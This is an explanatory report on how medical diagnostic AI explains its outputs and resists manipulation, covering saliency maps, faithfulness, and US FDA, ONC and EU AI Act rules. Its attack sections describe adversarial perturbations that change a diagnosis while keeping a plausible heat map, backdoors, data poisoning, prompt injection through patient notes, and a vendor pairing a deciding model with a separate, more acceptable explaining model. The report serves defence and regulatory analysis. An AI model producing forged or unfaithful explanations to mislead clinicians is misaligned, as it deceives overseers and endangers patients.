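# Medical AI that must explain its diagnoses and resist manipulation

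## What it means for a medical AI to explain itself and to resist manipulation

Medical AI is software that applies patterns from past patient data to a clinical task, such as finding a fracture on an X-ray, estimating a patient's risk of sepsis or suggesting a drug. Much of it now consists of neural networks, in which millions or billions of learned numbers, called parameters, together produce each output. Even the developers cannot tell from those numbers why the model made a particular diagnosis. Clinicians want an explanation because they are responsible for what happens to the patient. An explanation is whatever the system or its labelling offers as the basis for an output, in a form clinicians can check. They also need the system to keep working when someone tampers with its images, data or instructions.

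A doctor who can see the basis for an AI's diagnosis may notice that the diagnosis is wrong, whether because of an honest error or sabotage. But the AI also produces the explanation, so a person who can falsify the diagnosis may be able to falsify the explanation too.

### A chest X-ray in a diagnostic model

Suppose a patient with a cough has a chest X-ray at a public primary care centre in Singapore, where Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, studied a pilot program with the commercial system Lunit INSIGHT CXR. The image shows a mass, possibly a tumour, in the right lung. The model receives the X-ray as a grid of numbers, x, with one brightness value per pixel. The model is a function f that converts x into scores for possible abnormalities, and the software compares the scores with a threshold to produce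 its result, F(x).

People choose the threshold. The Singapore team lowered it from the default of 0.15 to 0.10 so the system would miss fewer abnormal films. At that setting it caught 93.2% of abnormal X-rays (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 71.7% of normal ones (its specificity). A film that scores 0.12 counts as normal at the default but abnormal at the team's setting. A small amount of tampering can also change the result most easily when a score is this close to the threshold.

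The system's result determines how soon a radiologist reads the X-ray. The doctor sees the film with a heat map and a table of findings. If the system has sorted the film as normal, the doctor may send the patient home at once. A radiologist still reports on the film by the following day, and the clinic can call the patient back. Abnormal films go to a radiologist the same day. Doctors can override the sorting in either direction. In this clinic, a false "normal" therefore delays the radiologist's reading but does not prevent it. Other workflows may lack this safeguard.

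### Forms of explanation

The heat map is a saliency map, which colours the parts of an image by their estimated importance to the prediction. *Secure Diagnostics* (Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to compute one. The simplest takes the derivative of a finding's score with respect to each pixel, |∂f/∂x|, and highlights pixels where a tiny change in brightness would change the score a lot. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. Grad-CAM combines derivatives with the features in a late layer of the network, which gives a coarser map. All of these are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method computes them after the prediction, and they may not reflect what the model did.

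According to the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, such a map lets the person reading the image judge whether the output relates to the appropriate area or to one that should not matter. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, repeat the common criticism that the map shows which parts of the image are relevant but not how the model processes them. For example, a bright patch over a mass fits a diagnosis of tumour and one of pneumonia equally well.

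When the inputs are measurements, the explanation can list how much each one contributed to the output. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) expresses this as f(x) = Σ g(f, x)ᵢ, where the explanation g gives each input a share of the output f(x). A pneumonia score of 0.60 might break down into 0.35 from low blood oxygen, 0.20 from fever and 0.05 from age. Many tools estimate these shares as Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

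A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result. For example, without the white patch in the right lung, the score would have stayed below the threshold. Such an explanation comes close to instructions for an attack. Baniecki and Biecek point out that counterfactuals and attacks on a model's predictions are closely related, but counterfactuals are used to interpret the model and attacks to deceive it.

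Language models can add a written rationale to their advice ("the patch has irregular edges and the patient smokes") and cite sources, such as a clinical guideline. A doctor can read the guideline to check whether it supports the advice, but this doesn't show whether the guideline had any part in producing it.

Finally, labelling describes the system as a whole, including the patients whose data trained it, the tests it went through and its error rates. Before trusting the tool, one of the Singapore doctors asked for its sensitivity, its specificity and the gold standard used to measure both. This information helps a doctor decide how much to trust the system in general, but it cannot show whether someone has altered a particular image.

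### Plausibility, faithfulness and stability

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what determined the output. A developer could train a second model to explain the first model's outputs by imitating human explanations. Its explanations would sound right, but nothing would ensure that they reflected the first model's computation.

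Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions does not help either. They imagine a system whose heat map marks random meaningful words in a text when the output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though none of the maps reflects how the model decided. A busy doctor might find such a system useful, but only until somebody broke the link between correct outputs and sensible maps, as an attacker would want to do.

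Researchers test faithfulness indirectly. In an erasure test, they delete the parts of the input the explanation marks as important and see whether the prediction changes. If it doesn't, the explanation was probably wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass every such test, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They want researchers to assess how faithful explanations are for particular tasks and kinds of input.

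Written rationales pose a harder problem. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings of their answers, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that this training may make the models' explanations less faithful. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

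Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when the input changes in ways that should not matter. Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on explanations, set out several formal versions. One common version runs, in slightly adapted symbols:

if distance(x, x′) ≤ ε and F(x) = F(x′), then distance(g(x), g(x′)) ≤ τ.

Two nearly identical X-rays with the same diagnosis should have nearly identical heat maps. This requirement applies only when the diagnoses match, because "why is this a tumour?" and "why is this pneumonia?" are different questions and may need different answers.

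Stability is easier to measure than faithfulness, but a stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful. A method that always coloured the centre of the chest would be perfectly stable and would explain nothing. An explanation that changes sharply between two near-identical films may be a bad one, but it may also faithfully reflect a sharp change in the model's own computation. Baniecki and Biecek attribute the fragility of image explanations partly to the vulnerability of the network itself.

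### Ways of manipulating the system

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a model's output or explanation wrong. Because the attacker calculates the change, it can do far more damage than random noise of the same size. Researchers limit its size with a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed to any one input value. On an image with brightness levels from 0 to 255, a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker shift each pixel by at most four levels.

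Prompt injection is a weakness specific to language models, in which the model treats text in its input as an instruction. For example, a doctor may ask a model to summarise an uploaded referral letter, and the model may instead follow a sentence in the letter as an instruction.

Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from or looks up, so that its later outputs are wrong. The taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes a delayed variant called a backdoor. The attacker plants a pattern in some training images, and the trained model errs when the same pattern appears in a new image. The attacker must control both the training data and the later image.

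An attacker can control part of a system without knowing how its model works. In the hospital system described in *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*, the image archive sends each X-ray to a server, which returns a classification and a heat map to the archive for the radiologist to view. A person with access to that route might alter the X-rays without knowing anything about the model. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as a test of the worst case. A successful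 white-box attack proves that a weakness exists but provides little evidence about whether an outsider could find it.

The manipulator may also be the vendor. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) describes how whoever runs the whole system can use one model to make the decisions and another, more acceptable model to produce the explanations.

### Four outcomes of an attack

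An attack can change a system's diagnosis, its explanation, both, or neither. Before an attack, for example, a system might label the film with the mass correctly and highlight the right spot.

| Diagnosis | Explanation | Name | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No successful attack | "Mass", with the mass highlighted |
| Unchanged | Changed | Explanation-only attack | "Mass", with the shoulder highlighted |
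| Changed | Unchanged | Explanation-preserving attack | "Pneumonia", with the mass highlighted |
| Changed | Changed | Dual attack | "Pneumonia", with some other area highlighted |

An explanation-only attack, which Noppel and Wressnegger call prediction-preserving, can do harm even when the diagnosis is right. A doctor who sees an absurd justification for a correct finding may discard the finding. Vadillo and colleagues add that a wrong explanation of a correct diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment.

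A doctor can notice a dual attack if the highlighted area has nothing to do with pneumonia. But a more careful attacker will move the highlight to an area that fits the false diagnosis, so that the explanation supports it.

The explanation-preserving attack defeats, by design, a doctor's check that the system relied on the right part of the image. The altered film and its heat map both look like the originals, so a doctor who would have accepted the heat map before the attack will still accept it. The patient goes home with antibiotics instead of getting the CT scan they needed. Only an independent reading of the film can catch the error, and the doctor doesn't need a heat map for that.

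However, a doctor might notice that the changed label no longer fits the map, as when a film marked "normal" has a bright patch in one lung. Vadillo and colleagues acknowledge this inconsistency and describe how an attacker can avoid it with an ambiguous explanation that suits both diagnoses, such as mass and pneumonia. Some displays also hide the mismatch. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) evaluated the Turkish system hChestXR, which scores eight findings from 1 to 100 and shows an overlay only for those above 50. An attack that lowered a score from 80 to 40 would remove that finding's overlay, and a doctor expects no overlay on a healthy film.

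Vadillo and colleagues reason that nearly any attack will fool a user with no expertise, while only ambiguity will fool an expert. They also describe an attack on experts that needs no forged explanation, in which the attacker makes the model agree with a mistake the doctor has already made. Expertise only helps doctors who apply it, and people tend to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems (automation bias). A doctor influenced by this bias may accept "pneumonia" without checking it against anything, and then even a clumsy dual attack succeeds.

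### Whether explanation helps or harms security

One hypothesis is that explanations make a system safer because they expose bad outputs. A manipulated model must base its wrong answer on something, and a faithful explanation will show what. Noppel cites an image classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark, a flaw that heat maps revealed. Heat maps can also reveal the trigger of a backdoor, and some defences use them to detect it.

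The opposing hypothesis is that explanations give attackers something else to forge or exploit. Noppel argues that forgeable explanations may leave a system more vulnerable than having none, since operators may accept a good-looking explanation without scrutiny. Imam (2024), in *Adversarial Examples on XAI-Enabled DT for Smart Healthcare Systems*, warns that adversaries can also use explanations to learn how a black-box model works. A persuasive explanation also makes a new kind of deception possible, which Vadillo and colleagues describe as convincing an expert that the model's error is correct.

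Both hypotheses could hold, for different systems and different attackers. Noppel and Wressnegger put a condition on the hopeful one: explanations can be an effective tool against attacks if an adversary cannot mislead the methods that produce them. The doctor must also examine the explanation and be able to recognise a bad one. Testing which hypothesis fits a given system would require attacking it with and without its explanations and counting how many false diagnoses doctors accept each time.

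## The US rule that exempts decision-support software if clinicians can review its reasons

US law gives the developers of some medical software a reason to explain it. The law does not count software as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and it meets three other conditions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, then does not review it before it goes on sale. The FDA examines a device's security during that review, so a developer who explains the software well enough to earn the exemption also avoids the security examination.

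Congress created the exemption on 13 December 2016 in the 21st Century Cures Act, which amended the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA published draft guidance in 2017 and 2019, final guidance in September 2022 and a new version on 6 January 2026, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026). The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), replaced that one on 29 January with a minor correction that deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. The guidance is not binding, so a developer may satisfy the statute in another way, provided that clinicians can still review the basis for the recommendations.

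### The four criteria

Software escapes the definition of a device only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines and published studies.
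3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The chest X-ray system in Singapore would fail the first criterion because it analyses an image. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that highlights abnormalities in an image and rates their severity. Such software stays under FDA regulation however faithful its saliency maps are, so the exemption gives developers no reason to improve them.

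Whether software counts as a device can depend on the form in which it receives a clinical finding. A program that analyses a scan is a device, but one that works from the radiologist's written report may not be. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Routine vital signs from separate appointments generally do not form a pattern, but five successive intervals between heartbeats do, even when the software takes them from the patient's record.

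The rule always treats software that analyzes X-rays as a device but may exempt software that ranks drugs, even though the X-ray software's output can be easier for a clinician to check. A radiologist can look at an X-ray and disagree with the software within seconds, whereas checking a drug ranking against twenty clinical trials might take an afternoon.

The third criterion, on recommendations, limits both the audience and the form of the output. Software that advises patients or their carers is a device. For clinicians, the FDA accepts a list of options, which the software may rank, but not a specific diagnosis or treatment directive. Under the 2022 guidance, software that offered a single recommendation was therefore a device. The FDA still interprets the statute that way, but since January 2026 it does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate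 and the software meets the other criteria, a policy called enforcement discretion. Its examples include a program that recommends one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Such software is still legally a device, so the FDA could start regulating it without a new act of Congress.

### What a clinician must be able to review

For criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers provide four kinds of information.

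The developer should state the intended use, including which professionals the software is for and which patients it covers. A kidney specialist may be able to judge advice about dialysis that a general practitioner would have to take on trust.

The developer should also identify the required inputs and explain in plain language how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be. A doctor who knows that a recommendation depends on a patient's potassium level may notice that the latest result is six months old.

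A plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation comes next. The account of the method can summarise the general approach, such as a pooled analysis of clinical studies, an expert panel, statistical modelling or machine learning. The description of the data should let clinicians judge whether the patients in it resemble their own, for example in sex, ethnicity and disease, and whether the developer followed good practice, such as testing the algorithm on different data from those used to build it. The validation results should show any patient groups in which the algorithm was not tested or its performance varied widely.

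Finally, the software's output should give the relevant facts about the individual patient and identify what is unknown, including any input values that are missing, corrupted or unexpected. Only this information has to change from patient to patient; the first three kinds can be fixed text in the labelling.

The FDA illustrates all four with software that suggests treatments for end-stage kidney disease. The program takes the diagnosis, test results and demographics from the patient's record and compares them with practice guidelines. The doctor sees which guidelines it used, how this patient matches the criteria for each treatment, and whether any expected information was missing from the record.

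These recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. The FDA also warns against overloading clinicians with information. It wants the information most relevant to the decision to come first, with more detail available on request. It says some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for the output.

None of this requires explanations to be faithful. The FDA comes closest in an example about software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The software failed criterion 4 partly because clinicians could not see which variables most influenced a recommendation. It also failed because the developer had not adequately disclosed the inputs and had given too little detail about the 100,000 training cases from 10 clinical sites, such as how they were spread across sites and ethnic groups.

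A developer could answer the objection about variables by listing the inputs and their weights. But the FDA sets no test for whether such a list is faithful or stable. Clinicians cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, and the FDA would not check it either, because it does not review exempt software.

This approach is reasonable to defend because the criterion concerns the medical basis for a recommendation, which a doctor can check without knowing how the software produced the recommendation. If a guideline recommends a drug for patients with a certain test result, and this patient has that result, the recommendation is sound even if the software reached it in a strange way. This defence works well for software that applies guidelines, but it is weaker for a model that has learned its own patterns from 100,000 patient records, because there may be no guideline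 or study that confirms or contradicts those patterns.

### Time pressure and automation bias

The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails criterion 4, whatever information comes with it, because doctors need time to review the basis for a recommendation. An alarm that detects sepsis from a patient's record is therefore a device, even if it lists every measurement that set it off. A program that reads a radiologist's findings and advises whether to move a stroke patient to a specialist centre is also a device.

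Several of the FDA's examples come in pairs that differ mainly in urgency. A program that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can qualify for enforcement discretion. If the same program predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours, it is a device that the FDA will regulate. Enforcement discretion also covers software that assigns patients with chronic back pain to a course of care, but not software that does this for patients with acute back pain after an injury.

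The FDA bases this rule on automation bias, which it divides into errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. The FDA reasons that urgency makes automation bias worse because people have no time to look at other information, and it cites a 2004 paper on time-critical decision support. It also considers how much of the task the software automates.

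In 2022 the FDA discussed automation bias and urgency under criterion 3, when deciding whether software merely supported a clinician's decision. Faruq and Deoras confirm that the agency has removed the time-critical test from that criterion but still applies it under criterion 4. Because urgent software fails criterion 4, it cannot qualify for enforcement discretion, which is available only to software whose sole failing is that it gives one recommendation instead of several.

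Doctors need time to review the software's reasons, but those who have time may still not review them. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA writes that the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the underlying evidence. It does not ask developers to measure how often clinicians do so or how often they catch a wrong recommendation, so software can meet criterion 4 even if no clinician reads its explanations.

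### The security duties that come with being a device

Software that remains a device may have to meet security requirements that exempt software does not. The main ones are in section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a section Congress enacted in December 2022 (Morgan Lewis, *From Vulnerability to Violation*, 2025). It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet, and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. Under the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a device with a USB port or a Bluetooth radio counts as able to connect, even if the manufacturer never meant it to go online.

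A manufacturer that applies to market a cyber device must do three things:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and issue updates on a regular schedule, or as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks;
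- provide a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device.

When somebody discovers a flaw in a common component, a hospital can use the bill of materials to find which of its devices contain that component.

The current version of the FDA's cybersecurity guidance dates from 3 February 2026 and replaced one from June 2025. It covers all devices, but only makes recommendations for those that need no application before sale. For the others, weak security can keep a product off the market. The FDA gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. If the manufacturer could not supply adequate data, the agency would probably refuse to treat the software as equivalent to a product already on sale, and showing such equivalence is the usual route to clearance.

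Some of the controls the FDA recommends could help prevent manipulated diagnoses. It advises manufacturers to verify that data came from a trusted source and was not altered on the way. It warns them not to rely on simple error-detecting codes, which catch accidental noise but not deliberate changes. With a proper check, a server could reject an X-ray altered between the hospital's image archive and the model. The check would not catch changes made before the archive authenticated the image, or make the model less sensitive to small perturbations.

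The FDA addressed the model itself in January 2025, in draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, the draft names seven AI-specific risks for manufacturers of cyber devices to address:

| Risk | What it means |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone plants false or altered data for the model to learn from |
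| Model inversion and stealing | Someone works out private training data from the model's outputs, or copies the model |
| Model evasion | Someone crafts an input, such as a perturbed scan, that the model gets wrong |
| Data leakage | Someone gains access to confidential data through the system |
| Overfitting | The model has learned its training examples too closely and copes badly with changed ones |
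| Model bias | The model performs worse for some patients, and an attacker may cause or exploit this |
| Performance drift | The model gets worse as the data it receives change |

The last three can also arise without an attacker. Of the seven risks, model evasion is closest to the altered X-rays discussed earlier, but an attack that changes only the explanation does not fit neatly under any of them.

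The draft is not yet final. The FDA placed it on the lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it moved to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises device companies, already describes a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about matters such as data poisoning in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. Some of the questions concerned products whose only outside connection was a single USB port. The firm sees only its own clients' cases, but these show that a draft can shape a review before it is final.

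### One treatment recommender on both sides of the line

Two of the FDA's examples show that a device and exempt software may differ very little. Both programs use the patient's diagnosis and demographics, and rank treatments by analysing the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. Neither analyses images or supports urgent decisions. Yet the program that ranks chemotherapy drugs is exempt, while the one that ranks treatments for depression is a device.

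The cancer program passes because of what it shows the doctor. A developer could therefore bring the depression program out of device regulation by adding the same information:

| | Depression program as a device | The same program, made exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs from the patient's record | Identified | Identified |
| Full reports of the clinical studies | Unavailable | Available, with a summary of each study's strength |
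| Studies that best match this patient | Not identified | Identified |
| Warnings from the drug labels | Not shown | Shown |
| Section 524B | Applies if the program is a cyber device and needs an FDA application | Does not apply |

The developer would not have to change the database, the ranking method or the servers, so an attacker would find the same weaknesses in both versions.

Suppose that 45% of patients in one trial improved on a certain drug, and someone with access to the database changes the figure to 65%, moving the drug from third place to first. A psychiatrist using the exempt version can open the full trial report and see that the figure should be 45%, while one using the device version sees only the ranking. But if section 524B applied, the developer of the device version would have had to satisfy the FDA that it had reasonable protection against tampering, which might have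 stopped the attack.

The exempt version protects the patient only if the psychiatrist reads the report, because a short summary generated from the database would repeat the false figure. Even a careful reader would miss an attack that deleted an unfavourable trial instead of changing a number, because every report on the screen would be genuine and would agree with the ranking.

### How far the exemption weakens security

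For software like the depression program, then, a better explanation removes the FDA's security review before sale. The antibiotic program is legally a device, but it is probably exempt from the review in practice too. Under the single-recommendation policy, the FDA does not intend to enforce the act's requirements for that software, and those requirements include Section 524B.

Software never qualifies for the exemption just by explaining its reasons. The other criteria keep software for image analysis and urgent decisions, where a manipulated output could do harm quickly, under FDA regulation. Even without the exemption, Section 524B would not cover every program, because it applies only when a manufacturer must submit an application. Exempt functions often come in the same product as a device. When they do, the FDA counts software for the product's other functions among the "related systems"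 whose risks the manufacturer must consider. As a last resort, the government can bring exempt software back under regulation by a formal order, after notice and public comment, if it finds that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

Language models make the gap more important. The FDA lists machine learning among the acceptable methods, and nothing in the four criteria excludes language models. A model that reads a patient's notes, suggests several treatments and cites a guideline for each could supply much of what criterion 4 requires. It would also be open to prompt injection through text hidden in the notes. The draft on AI-enabled devices would not apply to it, because the draft covers only software that meets the definition of a device, as King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device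 Software Functions* explains. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) began asking for views on generative AI, but its discussion paper also concerns devices, and Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* points out that it sets no policy.

Developers of exempt software still have other security duties. The most general is the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, which requires hospitals and companies that handle patient records for them to protect electronic patient information against disclosure, improper alteration and loss. The rule covers the notes that the depression program reads, but it may not cover the database of published trials, which contains no identifiable patients. No regulator checks that the software complies with the rule before a hospital starts using it.

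Hospitals can also require a bill of materials, test results or a completed security questionnaire before they buy software, as many do for devices. A large hospital group has the staff to assess these and the purchasing power to insist on them, but a small clinic may have neither. States can add terms too, as Utah has for an AI prescription assistant. In the EU, by contrast, the law requires both transparency and cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems, so a developer cannot neglect one in favor of the other.

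### The health-record rule on source attributes

Another federal rule required explanations without offering an exemption in return. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. The certified software supports more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians, according to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*. Since January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes" of the tool. These cover who built and funded the tool, its purpose and intended patients, its known risks, the data it learned from, its validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

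Much of this overlaps with criterion 4. But the rule also covered tools that could never qualify for the FDA exemption, such as sepsis alerts, if they were part of the certified software. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks, which included analysing their robustness and security. Federal rules therefore required an exempt treatment recommender inside a hospital's record system to explain its recommendations, and required developers to consider how it might fail or be attacked.

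In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove these requirements, which it called the AI "model card". Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the office argued nobody had demonstrated their clinical usefulness and cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first argument has some merit, because a list of 31 attributes doesn't help patients if doctors don't open it. But a hospital's technical staff could still use the list when choosing a tool.

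ONC finalised the rule on 26 October 2026. It had proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria (Covington, 2026, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*), but it dropped 14 and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The final rule still eliminates the model card, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule*. According to Nonalgorithmic, it also eliminates the risk-management duty. ONC kept all the privacy and security criteria, according to the investment writer Gayed (2026) in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*. Those criteria cover controls in the record software, such as user logins and encryption, and do not test whether an AI tool inside it withstands manipulation.

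The final text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, except for a few amendments that start on 1 January 2027. The old requirements therefore formally remain in force until the end of December 2026. After that, developers who want the FDA exemption will still have to disclose much of the same information to clinicians. Sepsis alerts cannot qualify for the exemption, so their developers will have to follow the FDA's device rules and meet their hospital customers' demands.

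## The EU's double demand: transparency and cybersecurity for AI medical devices

The EU's AI Act will require companies that sell diagnostic AI systems in the EU to enable hospitals to interpret the systems' output and to protect the systems against attack. US law partly separates these two demands. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but these duties will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028.

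### One device under two laws

The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), from 2017, governs software with a medical purpose, such as a program that looks for tumours on chest X-rays. A related regulation, the IVDR, covers tests on samples such as blood. Both require manufacturers to control their software's risks, but neither explicitly deals with risks specific to AI. The AI Act adds rules for those risks, and a manufacturer must comply with both the AI Act and the regulation that covers its product.

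In June 2025 two groups of national representatives, the Medical Device Coordination Group and the Artificial Intelligence Board, endorsed joint guidance on how the laws fit together. Known as MDCG 2025-6, it consists of 36 questions and answers and is not binding. According to MDCG (2025), an AI system with a medical purpose is high-risk under the Act if it meets two conditions:

- the AI system is itself a medical device, or is a safety component of one;
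- device law requires a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products, to assess the device before it goes on sale.

The second condition depends on the device's risk class. Devices in classes IIa, IIb and III need a notified body, while most in class I, the lowest, do not. Most AI devices are in class IIa or above. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists diagnostic imaging and clinical decision-support software among the products that usually need a notified body. The program that ranks chemotherapy drugs, which is exempt in the US, would therefore probably be high-risk in the EU, however well it explained its rankings.

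Hospitals that build their own systems are an exception. If a hospital meets the MDR's conditions for in-house devices, it needs no notified body, so its chest X-ray model is not classed as high-risk, though the same model would be if a company sold it. MDCG acknowledges that in-house AI carries risks and promises more guidance.

The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements during the MDR assessment, using a single set of technical documents, so a manufacturer does not need two separate certifications. Every high-risk device must meet both the transparency and cybersecurity requirements, but for classes IIa and IIb, the notified body may examine the documents of only a representative sample of a manufacturer's devices.

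### What the three articles require

*Article 13* of the AI Act, on transparency, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". For a medical device, the provider is the manufacturer, and the deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, often a hospital. MDCG warns against equating the deployer with the "user" in device law, who is the individual professional or layperson operating the device. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy much of Article 13 with documents that the hospital's technical staff read but its doctors never see.

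Those documents are the instructions for use. They must be correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers, and must include:

- the system's purpose, and its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as tested;
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce any of these, or endanger patients;
- where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients and details of the data behind it;
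- where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output;
- the measures for human oversight, including technical ones that help people interpret the output.

The first two items require the explanation to cover security. If a manufacturer's tests show that small changes to an X-ray often switch the device's finding from "mass" to "normal", the manufacturer has to tell the hospital. The hospital can then restrict access to its image archive or have a radiologist sooner read the films that the device labels normal. However, an attacker who obtained the same document would learn which weakness to exploit.

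*Article 14*, on human oversight, concerns the individual doctor more directly. The manufacturer must supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. The requirement applies only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The MDCG gives the example of a highly autonomous surgical robot, whose software should not let a person intervene at a critical moment if that would put the patient at risk.

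Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of this mention and describes it as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. But a tired doctor could read the manufacturer's warning in the instructions and a reminder on the screen, and still accept a false "normal". Article 14 does not require the manufacturer to measure how often this happens.

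Unlike the US exemption, Article 14 does not exclude urgent decisions. Oversight measures must suit the risks and the context of use, so the manufacturer of a sepsis alarm has to work out what a doctor can realistically check in the time available.

Training might help, but the EU has weakened the duty to provide it. The Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires them only to take measures that support AI literacy. They do not have to guarantee any particular level.

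Article 15 requires providers to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout the system's life. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and providers may use backups to achieve this. If a system continues to learn after sale, the provider must also limit the risk that its biased outputs become its future training data. Systems must also withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit their weaknesses and alter their use, outputs or performance.

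Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to AI. The article lists data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause a mistake) and attacks on confidentiality, as well as flaws in the model. Prompt injection is not on the list, but text that makes a language model give the wrong advice fits the description of adversarial examples.

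Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds, such as the perturbation budget a chest X-ray model must withstand or how many diagnoses may change under attack. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. For now, two manufacturers could test the same model against attacks of very different strength and both call the result appropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the provisions.

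### Whether the law requires an explanation

Answers 14 to 16 in the joint guidance deal with transparency, explainability and accountability. MDCG writes that transparency and explainability are "not only expectations but binding obligations" for high-risk devices. Manufacturers must ensure that deployers can understand the "logic, limitations, and behaviour" of the AI and how it reaches its outputs. They should provide interpretation tools and interfaces for this purpose.

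This goes further than Article 13, which requires that deployers can interpret the output. Interpreting an output means understanding it and knowing what to do with it, whereas explaining it means giving the basis for it. Suppose the chest X-ray system gives a film a score of 0.12. A doctor who knows the threshold, the error rates and the kinds of patients in the tests can interpret that score and decide whether to send the film to a radiologist, but still does not know which part of the image raised it.

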